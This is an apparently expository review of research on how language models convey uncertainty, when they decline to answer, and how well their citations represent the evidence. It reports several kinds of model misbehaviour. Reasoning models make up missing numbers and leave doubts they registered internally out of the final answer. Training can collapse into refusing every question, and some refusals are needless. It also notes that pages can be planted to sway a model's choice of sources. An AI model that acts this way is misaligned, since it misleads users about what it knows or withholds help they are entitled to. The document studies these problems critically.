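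Extra training on scientific papers may make the mismatch worse. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared science-trained models with the general models they came from. On average, the science-trained models gave lower probabilities to their own words but sounded more certain. The differences in tone were small; one science model scored 4.82 for certainty on a scale from 1 to 6, against 4.77 for its parent. However, the larger version of the same model gave higher probabilities to its words than its parent did. Scientists may trust a specialised model more, but these results don't justify taking its tone as evidence.

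Models may misstate their confidence partly because they choose the wrong words for it, even when they estimate it well. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) used controlled stories to test whether models choose expressions of certainty that fit the evidence, and found their performance limited and unreliable.

The simplest method is to prompt the model to reflect on its own certainty, as *MetaFaith* (2025) does without retraining. The strongest results come from *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to put a confidence score after each sentence and rewarded scores that matched how closely the model's repeated answers agreed. It also rewarded accuracy and calibration.

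The models also had to predict how well their scores would match. If an answer's scores matched better than average and the prediction was accurate, training gave the answer up to twice as much weight. A separate model then replaced the scores with suitable hedges. Developers can adapt these hedges to different readers without repeating the training.

The table gives the faithfulness score, where 1 is perfect, and then the share of right answers, both averaged over ten tests.

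| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60, 31% right | 0.54, 55% right |
| *MetaFaith* prompts | 0.67, 28% right | 0.63, 51% right |
| Training on hedged example answers | 0.66, 31% right | 0.67, 38% right |
| Reinforcement learning without self-prediction | 0.77, 40% right | 0.51, 59% right |
| Reinforcement learning with self-prediction | 0.84, 41% right | 0.83, 57% right |
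| The same, with scores turned into hedges | 0.82, 41% right | 0.83, 57% right |

Self-prediction made a large difference to Qwen and a smaller one to Llama. The final hedged answers scored higher than those of much larger models given *MetaFaith* prompts, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61). But Gemini got 78% of the questions right, so most users would still be better off with its answers. The test shows that developers can train small models to hedge faithfully without losing accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the same training works as well in the largest assistants.

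Training for faithful hedging compares the model's words with its own repeated answers, so it needs no answer key. This makes it appealing for contested questions, but a model's answers can agree with each other even when experts disagree. If a model has picked up sellers' claims about the migraine supplement, all ten of its answers may agree with them, and the faithful wording would then be a flat assertion. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge can fix them.

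A faithful hedge such as "it is probably superexchange" also doesn't show whether the doubt comes from the model or from a split among physicists. Yona and colleagues argue that a single confidence score is not enough, because choosing between "I don't recall" and "it depends what you mean" requires the reason for the uncertainty. The same is true of choosing to say "specialists disagree".

### Making a doubtful claim less specific

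Instead of hedging a specific claim, a model can also make a vaguer one that is more likely to be true. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme illustrate this in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* with the question of which US city is the largest. A model that leans towards Los Angeles could answer "possibly Los Angeles" or "a coastal city". The vaguer answer is true of both New York, the largest by population, and Sitka, Alaska, the largest by area.

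Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question many times, and another model groups the answers that mean the same.
2. Starting from the most common answer, the system adds similar ones to form larger and larger sets. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because neighbouring dates are easier to describe together.
3. A model writes a claim that covers each set and, ideally, nothing outside it.
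4. The researchers use questions with known answers to find how large a set has to be to keep errors below a chosen rate.

The last step gives a statistical guarantee, provided new questions resemble the ones used to set the size. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a hard set of questions by answering less specifically. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, since vague answers are easier to get right. They can also be less useful. Someone filling in a form could check "possibly Los Angeles" but couldn't use "a coastal city".

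For a contested question, this approach could help an assistant find what specialists agree on. Most theorists accept that atomic vibrations are not the main cause of superconductivity in cuprates, so an assistant can say that with little risk and then describe the dispute over what the main cause is. However, the method builds its sets from the model's own answers, so the vaguer claim may exclude a leading theory if the model never mentions it.

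A more detailed claim about research findings is often safer. "The supplement helps some people" is vaguer than "the supplement relieves migraine", but it may still be false. A report of how many patients improved in three small trials is more specific and also true.

### What can replace the answer key?

Scoring-rule rewards require knowing which answers are right. Tan and colleagues state this as an assumption, and Yona and colleagues set contested claims aside in their 2026 paper. Lin and colleagues hoped in 2022 that calibration would help with questions that have no known answer, such as open problems in science, but tested it only on arithmetic.

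Entering one theory as the correct answer to a contested question would teach the model false certainty. If the answer key listed superexchange as the cause of superconductivity in cuprates, the model would get the highest reward by stating 100% confidence in that theory.

Expert opinion could replace the answer key. Suppose a survey found that 30% of physicists who work on cuprates favour superexchange. For each training attempt, the developer could pick one surveyed physicist at random and treat that person's view as the right answer. By the same algebra as before, the model would get the highest average reward by stating 30%. That number would be the share of physicists who favour the theory, not the probability that it is true, so the assistant would have to say "about three in ten specialists favour this" rather than "I am 30% sure". Good surveys of specialists are also rare, and their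 results depend on whom they count as a specialist.

Evidence grades cover many more claims. Lacombe and colleagues' climate test and Johnson's preventive-care test used experts' published judgements as an answer key for testing models, not for training them. A developer who trained a model on such grades would have to test it on grades it had not seen, and GRADE ratings would not teach it to recognise disputes.

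A developer could also ask specialists to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. For a question about cuprates, the rubric might require the answer to say that physicists disagree, describe the main schools of thought and date its information. A rubric can reward a firm statement that a question is open, which neither a percentage nor a hedge conveys well. But someone has to keep it up to date, because a rubric from September 2026 would not have covered the claim published in October. If the training set contained only contested questions, the model could learn to write "experts disagree" about everything, including whether vaccines cause autism. The set would also need settled and unknown questions, with a penalty for reporting a dispute that doesn't exist.

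Another option is to ask the model whether specialists agree on an answer. Physicists have no agreed answer to "What causes superconductivity in cuprates?", but "Do physicists agree on the cause?" has a known answer, which is no. A developer could therefore have the model give probabilities for "settled", "contested" and "unknown", and apply an ordinary scoring rule to them. The approach of Band and colleagues would also work if the reader had to judge from the assistant's answer whether specialists agree.

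Recognising that the cause of superconductivity is disputed should be easier than finding the cause, but the training experiments by Lin, Band, Damani, Tan and their colleagues didn't try to teach models to do this. They scored models on whether answers were right, so a good result doesn't show that a model can recognise a dispute.

Later research can supply some of the missing answers. A developer could take medical claims that were uncertain in 2015, give the model only the evidence from that year, and reward it according to what large trials later found. This would test whether the model's doubt was justified when the evidence was limited. It would exclude unresolved disputes, which may be the hardest, and a model that had already read about the later trials could use their results without its answers showing it.

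None of these substitutes can produce a right answer to a question about values. A developer can check whether an assistant correctly describes the law on euthanasia, the arguments on each side and how many people hold each view, but there is no correct probability for the claim that euthanasia should be legal.

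## When should a model say it does not know?

An assistant can lack an answer for three reasons, and each calls for a different reply. It may be missing a fact that some people know, nobody may have established the answer, or the question may have no answer as the user asked it.

| Why there is no answer | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | What is a little-known researcher's birthday? | The date exists, but the model doesn't have it; suggest where to look |
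| Nobody has established the answer | Does the migraine supplement work? | Nobody knows yet; describe the three small trials |
| The question has a false premise | Why do vaccines cause autism? | They don't; explain what the studies found |
| The question omits something the answer depends on | How much of a drug should a dog get, at so many milligrams per kilogram? | Ask what the dog weighs |

"Nobody knows" is a claim about the world, so it can be false. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, "I don't know" is an unhelpful reply, but "nobody knows" is a wrong one because the question is settled. If a developer's training counts both replies as declining to answer, the model can avoid penalties by describing settled questions as open.

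### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Models often guess even when users tell them not to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the real date is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such errors partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text is a good guide to how many are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a model that imitates the text well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. It could avoid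 these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would imitate the text poorly.

Later training could teach the model to decline, but most of the tests that developers compete on discourage it. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns zero. If two models are otherwise identical, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that declines when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might give some, but possibly less than it gives a passable answer containing invented facts.

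The argument shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how much of the guessing this incentive causes. Developers choose their own training rewards and can penalise wrong answers even if public leaderboards do not.

### A penalty that depends on the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

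*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold.

At a confidence threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper's text gives 2, which is a misprint. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should decline. Under ordinary grading, the same guess would earn 0.6 points on average. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer.

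Exams have long used penalties for wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, and they want the penalty in the main benchmarks, such as those for coding, rather than only in special tests for made-up facts.

Stating the threshold matters because the right threshold depends on the use. The penalty is the harm done by a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If a wrong drug dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 95%. For someone trying to remember a film title, a wrong guess might do half as much harm as a right one does good, which makes the threshold only 33%. A model with no information about the stakes has to be equally cautious in both cases.

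Like the scoring-rule rewards, the penalty requires an answer key. It also scores "I don't know" as zero, whatever the reason. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined is crude, since a model can also hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question.

### Testing questions that have no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether models decline when they should. They combined 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly, and sorted them into six overlapping types:

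- answer unknown, where no commonly agreed answer exists
- false premise
- stale, where the answer may have changed since the model's training
- subjective, where the answer depends on personal views or experience
- underspecified context, where the problem lacks a necessary detail
- underspecified intent, where it is unclear what the user wants

Some of the mathematics questions were ordinary word problems with everything before the final question deleted. That might leave "How many eggs does she sell?" without any mention of who she is or how many eggs she has.

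A reply counted as declining if it admitted ignorance, expressed doubt, pointed out a flaw in the question or answered only part of it. A small language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on about 88% of a sample.

The 20 models did well only on questions with unknown answers. They were nearly perfect on one set of these, but some almost never declined to answer on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size hardly helped, as the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama had similar average results.

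The good result on unknown answers is less informative than it looks, because the category includes any question without an agreed answer and so mixes unknown claims with contested ones. The judging model also gave the same mark to "I don't know", "nobody knows" and "experts disagree". A model could therefore get a perfect score without ever telling users which of these was true.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training two models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. Their rate of declining when they should fell by 24% on average. The rate also fell in mathematics and science, which such training emphasises. When a problem lacked a number, the reasoning models often made one up. They sometimes expressed doubts in their written reasoning but left them out of the final answer. Letting one of the models reason for longer improved its accuracy but not its ability to decline.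 *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally register that a problem is unsolvable without telling the user.

The likely cause is that training rewards right answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a model from the open Tülu 3 family after each stage of its training. Training on example answers and human preferences generally made it better at declining to answer, except on problems with missing details. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then undid some of the improvement, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

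A system prompt describing when to decline improved the results without causing many needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, but the improvement suggests that the models could already recognise many of the questions they should decline and had learned to answer them anyway. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

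### How often do current models decline?

The best recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test is designed to measure both what a model knows and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Models answer factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering without searching the web. Every question has a known answer, so the test covers only cases where a model lacks a fact that others know.

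When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leading models now do much better, although the company has since removed questions that had become too easy. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of answers right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

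The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals. The rate is easy to misread because a model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 refusals has a hallucination rate of 80%, although only 8% of its replies are wrong.

The published figures for the two leading models imply that Claude Fable 5.1, with a net score of 46, was wrong in about 22% of its replies. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that about 58.6% of its replies were right and 4.6% were wrong. The lower rows of the table apply the penalties of Kalai and colleagues to these results.

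| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 58.6 |
| Wrong | 22 | 4.6 |
| Declined or partly answered | 10 | 36.8 |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score losing 1 point per error (*t* = 0.5) | 46 | 54 |
| Score losing 3 points per error (*t* = 0.75) | 2 | 45 |
| Score losing 9 points per error (*t* = 0.9) | −130 | 17 |

Claude answers more questions correctly, but Gemini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about half a point. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, because nobody told the models about these penalties, and Claude might have declined to answer more often if it had been told.

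Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Because its net score was outside the top three, it must have got fewer than half the questions right and declined or partly answered at least about half. The hallucination rate can't show whether the model was good at recognising what it didn't know or declined many questions it could have answered.

By 17 November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked first and second on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Accuracy alone doesn't show how either model responds when it doesn't know the answer.

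A newer model may also decline less often than the one it replaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. On the public Omniscience questions, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as Mythos 5's, so the extra answers were probably right only about half the time. That may suit a user who can check them, but at a threshold of 0.75 the model should have declined most of those questions. In July, Anthropic had also reported a surprising number of cases in which another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

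At least one leaderboard has moved towards the scoring that Kalai and colleagues want. Since October 2026, the main index from Artificial Analysis (2026) has given a 10% weight to accuracy on the Omniscience test and a 5% weight to avoiding hallucinations. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Under these weights, one more guess would raise its expected score only if the guess had at least a 65% chance of being right. This deters guessing, but it applies to only 15% of the index. Another 10% comes from a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know".

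### Training a model to decline

In 2023, researchers introduced refusal-aware tuning. They asked a model questions with known answers, kept the answers it got right, replaced the others with an admission that it was unsure, and then trained the model on the result. Like other fixed labels, these admissions can go out of date.

More recent methods use reinforcement learning with a three-way reward. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. The training compares several replies to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

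Suppose a model gives two wrong answers and declines twice. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, all four replies get 0 and the model learns nothing. With the three-way reward, a wrong answer gets −1 and declining gets 0, so the average is −0.5. Declining is above average and becomes more likely. If the model instead gives two right answers and declines twice, the average is 0.5 and declining becomes less likely. So the model learns to decline where it tends to be wrong and to answer where it tends to be right. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above 50%. A developer who wants more caution can increase the penalty for wrong answers.

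Under fixed three-way rewards, this training can also teach models to decline everything, as *KARL* (2026) describes. Most of the groups of replies that teach a model about declining contain only wrong answers and refusals, and every such group pushes the model towards declining. Once it declines every time, all the replies get the same reward and learning stops, even on questions it could have learned to answer.

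*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the proposal of Kalai and colleagues. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, but this penalty can fail too. The suggested fix resembles the scoring-rule rewards described earlier, in which the model always answers and states its confidence. Training with three-way rewards has worked in several experiments, so collapse does not always happen.

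*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards declining even more generously, giving 1 for a right answer or an open admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could get the maximum reward by never answering, but an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way declined 55.2% of questions in a set about little-known facts and 27.5% in a set of hard science questions. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model can get a high reward with the least change to its behaviour by keeping the answers it is confident in and expressing doubt about the rest.

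A high rate of declining isn't necessarily a fault, because the model may not know the answers. Evaluators can check this by making it answer the questions it declined. If it declined 40 questions and gets 30 of them right, most of its refusals were needless, but if it gets only 4 right, they were mostly justified.

Needless refusals make an assistant less useful. They also make its warnings less informative, as with the uniformly tentative answers in Johnson's preventive-care test. A developer who reports only how many errors a model avoids will miss these drawbacks.

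### When is there something better than declining?

When other people have the answer, the assistant should usually search before saying that it doesn't know. Searching takes a few seconds, and even a failed search can help the user if the assistant describes where it looked. A search can also show whether "nobody knows" is true, for example, by finding a recent review of the migraine supplement. But Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search finds nothing, a model with a search tool has the same incentive to guess as any other model.

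Sometimes a model can work out an answer it would otherwise guess. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. A reasoning model from the same company spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. Declining to answer would have been better than guessing, but not as good as counting the letters.

If a question lacks a detail, the assistant can often give the part of the answer that doesn't depend on it. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram. The assistant can't name a dose without the dog's weight, but it can tell the owner to multiply the weight in kilograms by five, which gives 50 milligrams for a 10-kilogram dog. It should also say that this rate is higher than vets usually prescribe and suggest confirming it with the vet. An assistant that only said "I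 don't know" would leave out this warning, which may be the most important part of the reply.

A less specific answer, like those Jiang and colleagues studied, can meet a confidence threshold that an exact answer doesn't. Suppose a model is 30% sure that a researcher was born on 30 September and 90% sure that the birthday is in autumn. At a threshold of 0.75, it should give the season and say that it doesn't know the date. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models should generally aim to give the most useful reply that meets the threshold. A model would then reply "I don't know" only when nothing more useful does.

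OpenAI's ranking puts a hedged right answer above no answer and a hedged wrong answer below it, so whether a model should offer a hedged guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm an error would do. It also depends on whether the user can check the answer. A guess at a film title gives the user something to look up, so even a 30% chance of being right may be worth offering if the assistant labels it as a guess. The same odds would be unacceptable for a dose of a child's medicine that the parent cannot check before giving it.

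## Do citations show how well a claim is supported?

An assistant can make a claim easier to check by citing a source. A citation is good evidence that the claim is well established only if it has three properties:

- existence: the source is real
- support: the source says what the assistant claims it says
- representativeness: the source reflects the state of the evidence as a whole

A reader can check that a source exists and supports the claim by opening one link. To check whether the source is representative of the research, the reader has to know what else has been published, because a report of a small trial can't cite a larger one that came out later.

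In 2025 Microsoft's Copilot told a Canadian journalist that NATO had 30 members and cited a 2023 article from the broadcaster CBC. The article was real and Copilot reported it accurately, but NATO had 32 members by 2025. The case comes from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, makes nearly the same distinction, separating whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A list of links often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

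### Training and testing models to cite

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was one of the first models to cite web pages. It was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web in a text-only browser, open pages and save passages, then write an answer citing those passages. OpenAI used a reward model to favour the answers that raters preferred. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) had to support its answers with word-for-word quotations. Raters found its answers plausible and supported for about 80% of a set of factual questions, and for about 90% of the rest when the model declined the third on which its confidence was lowest.

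Both teams saw that support from a source is not enough to show that a claim is true. WebGPT's developers warned that a capable model could learn to pick sources that raters find convincing, even if they don't fairly reflect the evidence. GopherCite's developers showed that a genuine quotation can support a false answer. When they asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the advertising slogan. Raters who see only the passages the model chose can reward it for real, relevant quotations but can't tell what evidence it left out.

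Researchers now usually score citations with two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements that the cited sources fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support the statement they accompany. The table shows a short answer about the migraine supplement, with its sources labelled by letter.

| Statement | Citations | Do the sources support it? |
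|---|---|---|
| Migraine affects about one person in seven. | A, B | Yes, both do |
| In three small trials, 27 of 45 patients improved on the supplement and 18 of 45 on a placebo. | C, D | C gives the figures; D is a seller's page without them |
| The supplement has no side effects. | E | No; E reports only that no patient left the trial early |
| Doctors recommend it before prescription drugs. | None | No |

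The sources support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations (A, B and C) help support a statement, so precision is 60%. Deleting citation D and the last two statements would raise both scores to 100% and improve the answer. But the scores would still be 100% if a trial of 2,000 patients had since found no benefit, because both measures are based only on the sources cited in the answer.

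### What audits have found

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that splits each medical answer into separate statements and compares them with the sources the answer cites. Wu, Wu and colleagues used it to test seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their cited sources, and some sources contradicted the statements they accompanied. Doctors who independently assessed the citations reached similar results.

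Web search seems to prevent broken links more easily than it prevents unsupported claims. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reports that four of the five models in an earlier round of the project often gave links that didn't work, but the one that searched before answering did not have this problem. In the later study, about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search still lacked support from its sources.

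Slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were nevertheless fully supported. If each statement had independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only about 17% of five-statement answers would have been fully supported (0.7 multiplied by itself five times). So unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of them. An unsupported statement may also be true, since a model can state a fact correctly but cite the wrong page.

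The largest audit of news answers is the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising, and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), ahead of accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

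Gemini accounts for much of the overall sourcing figure, which would be about 18% without it. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The study's design may have made Gemini look worse than it was in ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and in 54% of its answers Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, often by crediting the broadcaster without linking to it. The raters also worked for organisations with a stake in the result, and one of those organisations, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over copyright.

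Some citation problems depend little on the rater's sympathies. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three in its answer. The others included an article on a mumps outbreak in 2012. Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting the answer. Yle also complained that assistants presented personal blogs and established news organisations as equally reliable.

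The BBC's own raters found significant problems in 37% of answers, down from 51% in a study the BBC published in February 2025, so the assistants were already improving. The EBU hoped to repeat the research on a rolling basis (*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025), but Advanced Television was still quoting the October 2025 figures in July 2026 (*EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures are too old to describe the assistants people use now.

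Newer audits mostly cover "deep research" agents, which read many pages and write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes results from two benchmarks. On one, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's agent and 94% for Claude with search. On the other, which took its tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the lower score doesn't show that citations got worse.

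*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked whether AI agents' links worked, the linked pages were relevant, and the pages agreed with the claims. As the agents searched more deeply, factual accuracy fell while the surface measures of citation quality held steady. A longer report with more working links may therefore look better sourced but be less reliable.

An audit in the journal BMJ Open found that fabricated references still occur, but a real reference can be just as useless. *BizSage* (2026) checked the citations in literature surveys by several research agents, with twenty outputs from each. One agent, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. The paper's own system, also called BizSage, had no invented references among 894. The paper checked whether the cited works existed and were relevant, but not whether they supported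 the claims.

Readers may also lack a fact they need to judge a source that is real and relevant. In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots on election questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has an interest in this finding because it sells labels that would supply the information, but knowing that a site is partisan would matter to most voters.

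### What should an assistant do when sources conflict?

An assistant that searches will often find pages that disagree, and the right response depends on why they disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 questions with about nine search results each. Two annotators independently assigned each set of results to one of five categories, then settled their differences. A third annotator reviewed the label.

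| Category | Example | Questions | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | 161 | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | 115 | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | 115 | Report the disagreement and summarise each position neutrally |
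| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | 62 | Give the latest figure, perhaps mentioning older ones |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 5 | Ignore the inaccurate source |

Models then answered the questions from the search results, citing a source for each sentence. Another model judged whether each answer responded appropriately to the conflict, and it agreed with human judges on 89 of 100 examples.

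With an ordinary prompt, the best model was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on. Its sources supported 96% of its factual sentences, but only 68% of its answers suited the type of conflict. Good citations therefore didn't ensure that the model described the disagreement correctly.

Cattan and colleagues tried to improve this by having the model name the type of conflict before it answered. They also tested the model when they gave it the annotators' label. The table shows the share of Gemini's answers that were appropriate.

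| Category | Ordinary prompt | Model names the type first | Model receives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Complementary information | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36% | 73% | 88% |

Naming the type of conflict first doubled the share of good answers about real disagreements. With the ordinary prompt, models often gave only one view or leaned heavily towards it. The extra step slightly worsened answers to questions without a conflict, where the usual mistake is to express needless doubt. Identifying the type of conflict is also hard. When this was the only task, the most accurate model in the study matched the annotators 65% of the time. The models date from early 2025, so the pattern is more informative than the percentages.

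The category of conflicting opinions or research outcomes is too broad because it includes both questions about values, such as whether humans are fundamentally good, and medical questions that trials can answer. A neutral summary suits questions about values, but it can create false balance on a medical question if the evidence is much stronger on one side. The annotators were experts in language rather than medicine, and they were asked to recognise that sources disagreed, not to judge which had better evidence.

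The five examples of misinformation are too few to show how models handle false pages. NPR and NewsGuard ran a test using falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

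When a model does pick a side, it may do so for poor reasons. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on disputed yes-or-no questions, using real web pages that argued for each answer. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features that people tend to value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. A seller's page headed "Does this supplement relieve migraine?" could therefore influence such a model more than a systematic review with a technical title, and people can plant pages written to exploit this.

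*CITECHOICE* (2026) extends this work to agents that run their own searches. It examines how a document's presentation affects which sources the agents cite, without telling the model that documents are being compared. This bears on whether citations represent the evidence, because changing only a document's presentation leaves the quality of its evidence the same.

The user's wording can also affect which papers a system finds. In McGill OSS's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, the science writer Jonathan Jarry tested Consensus, a search tool that answers questions from academic papers. It gave a favourable answer when he asked about the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional therapy that applies suction to the skin. When he asked for the "scientific consensus" on cupping, it used different papers and reported a lack of high-quality evidence.

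### An answer with accurate citations that still misleads

Suppose that researchers run larger trials of the migraine supplement. A systematic review then combines all 12 trials, with 3,400 patients divided equally between supplement and placebo. In total, 41% improve on the supplement and 40% on the placebo, and none of the larger trials finds a benefit. One of the original small trials had 30 patients, of whom 10 of 15 improved on the supplement and 5 of 15 on the placebo. An assistant finds both papers and writes:

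> Studies conflict on whether the supplement relieves migraine (A, B). In a randomised trial, 67% of patients improved on the supplement and 33% on a placebo (A). A systematic review found no significant benefit (B).

Source A is the small trial and source B is the review. Both exist, and together they support every sentence, so citation precision and recall are both 100%. A reader who opened both links and checked only the cited findings would find no error. Yet the answer suggests that the evidence is evenly divided, even though the review covers more than a hundred times as many patients as the trial and already includes the trial in its results.

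This answer might well pass under Cattan and colleagues' scheme, because it reports conflicting research outcomes neutrally. To detect the problem, an evaluator would have to compare the size and quality of the studies and notice that one contains the other.

The best repair is to base the answer on the review:

> The supplement probably doesn't help, or doesn't help much. A review of 12 trials with 3,400 patients found that 41% improved on the supplement and 40% on a placebo (B). One early trial of 30 patients reported a large benefit, but the larger trials did not (B).

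If the assistant keeps both citations, it can still fix much of the problem by replacing "a randomised trial" with "a trial of 30 patients" and "a systematic review" with "a review of 12 trials, including that one". It should also delete "studies disagree". These details belong in the answer because many readers won't open the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

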